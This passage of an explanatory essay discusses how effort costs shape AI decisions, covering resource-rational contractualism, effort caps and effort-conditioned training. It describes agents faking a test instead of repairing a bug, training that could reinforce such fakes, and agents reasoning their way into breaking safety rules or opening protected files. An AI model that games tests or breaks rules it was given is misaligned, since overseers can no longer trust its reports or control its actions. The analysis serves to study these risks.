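Brains also seem to save energy when food is plentiful. When researchers artificially increased the energy supply in the memory circuits of flies and mice, the animals stored long-term memories better, which suggests that their brains had been using less energy than was available.

A trained model might have a similar built-in tendency to economize. If its developers penalized every token during training, it might keep using few tokens even after they became almost free. Its behavior would then depend on the penalty it learned in training rather than on what its users paid, and an extra penalty on dishonesty could keep working despite a large budget.

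### Saving effort on moral decisions

Some researchers want AI systems to economize on moral reasoning deliberately. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, which bases moral decisions on what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Because working out such an agreement can take a lot of time and computation, they propose that an AI choose among approximations that need less of both. It could ask the people involved, simulate a negotiation between them, or apply a rule that summarizes earlier agreements.

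In one version of the proposal, the AI picks the method with the highest expected value of:

(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person N) − cost of the method

Multiplying the gains favors agreements that benefit everyone. If two people gain three points each, the product is nine. If one gains five points and the other gains one, the total is still six, but the product is five.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 decisions an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator is unreachable. In half of the cases, an ordinary rule gave the right answer. In the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, so the researchers labeled breaking it as correct. Models told to follow rules used few tokens but did poorly on the second half. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both halves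 but used the most tokens. Models told to choose a method themselves tended to use rules for the easy cases and simulation more often for the hard ones, and their accuracy and token use fell in between.

In this design, effort affects how the AI decides what is right, not how attractive a wrong act is. Suppose simulating a negotiation takes four more units of effort than applying a rule and improves the result by two points. The AI should simulate when λ is below 0.5 and apply the rule when λ is above 0.5. It would therefore stick to rules when resources are scarce and look for exceptions when they are plentiful.

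Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the exceptions are justified. The test's hard cases were designed so that breaking the rule was correct. Jiang and Tang's agents also reasoned their way to exceptions, but they broke safety rules as a result. An AI that can put a lot of effort into a decision might make better moral judgments, or it might only rationalize breaking rules more convincingly.

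The formula's result also depends on the number of people and the unit used to measure their gains. If two people gain two points each, the product is 4, but if ten people do, it is 1,024. Measuring the same gains in units half as large would turn these products into 16 and about a million. For two people, a method with an effort cost of ten points would not be worthwhile with the original units but would be with the smaller ones, even though the decision is the same. A designer would have to adjust the effort cost for both the unit and the number of people.

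### Training a model to follow an effort setting

A cap on effort works differently from a penalty on each unit of effort. In the example, repairing the bug takes 8 units and faking the test takes 2, or 10 with the surcharge. Under a cap of 6 units per task, the agent with the reward term fakes the test because it can't fit the repair, while the agent with the surcharge can't fit either and stops. Under a cap of 9, both agents repair the bug. Under a cap of 12, every option fits and leftover effort has no other use, so the agent with the surcharge fakes the test for one extra point. A user can therefore turn that agent from honest to dishonest by raising the cap a few units.

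Kleinman and colleagues trained models to adjust their effort to an instruction in the prompt, such as "Let's spend 50% effort". They avoided charging a fixed price per token in training, because it would penalize hard problems too heavily. For each math problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a correct attempt earned reward only if its length was below:

effort setting × 2.5 × average length of the correct attempts

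The setting ran from 0.2 to 1. The instruction made little difference at first, but the models learned to follow it during training. They needed about a quarter to a half as many reasoning tokens as the original models to reach the same accuracy on math. They also spent more tokens on harder problems, and the control also worked in some subjects outside math.

The researchers trained on problems with known answers, so there was no test to fake. The same method could favor cheating if developers graded attempts with a faulty test. Suppose the setting is 0.5 and every accepted solution is an honest repair of 8 units. The limit is then 10 units, and the repairs are rewarded. If half the accepted solutions are instead fakes of 2 units, the average falls to 5 and the limit to 6.25. The honest repairs now exceed the limit and earn nothing, so training would reinforce only the fakes, which would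 lower the limit further. Developers could guard against this by auditing unusually short solutions before including them in the average.
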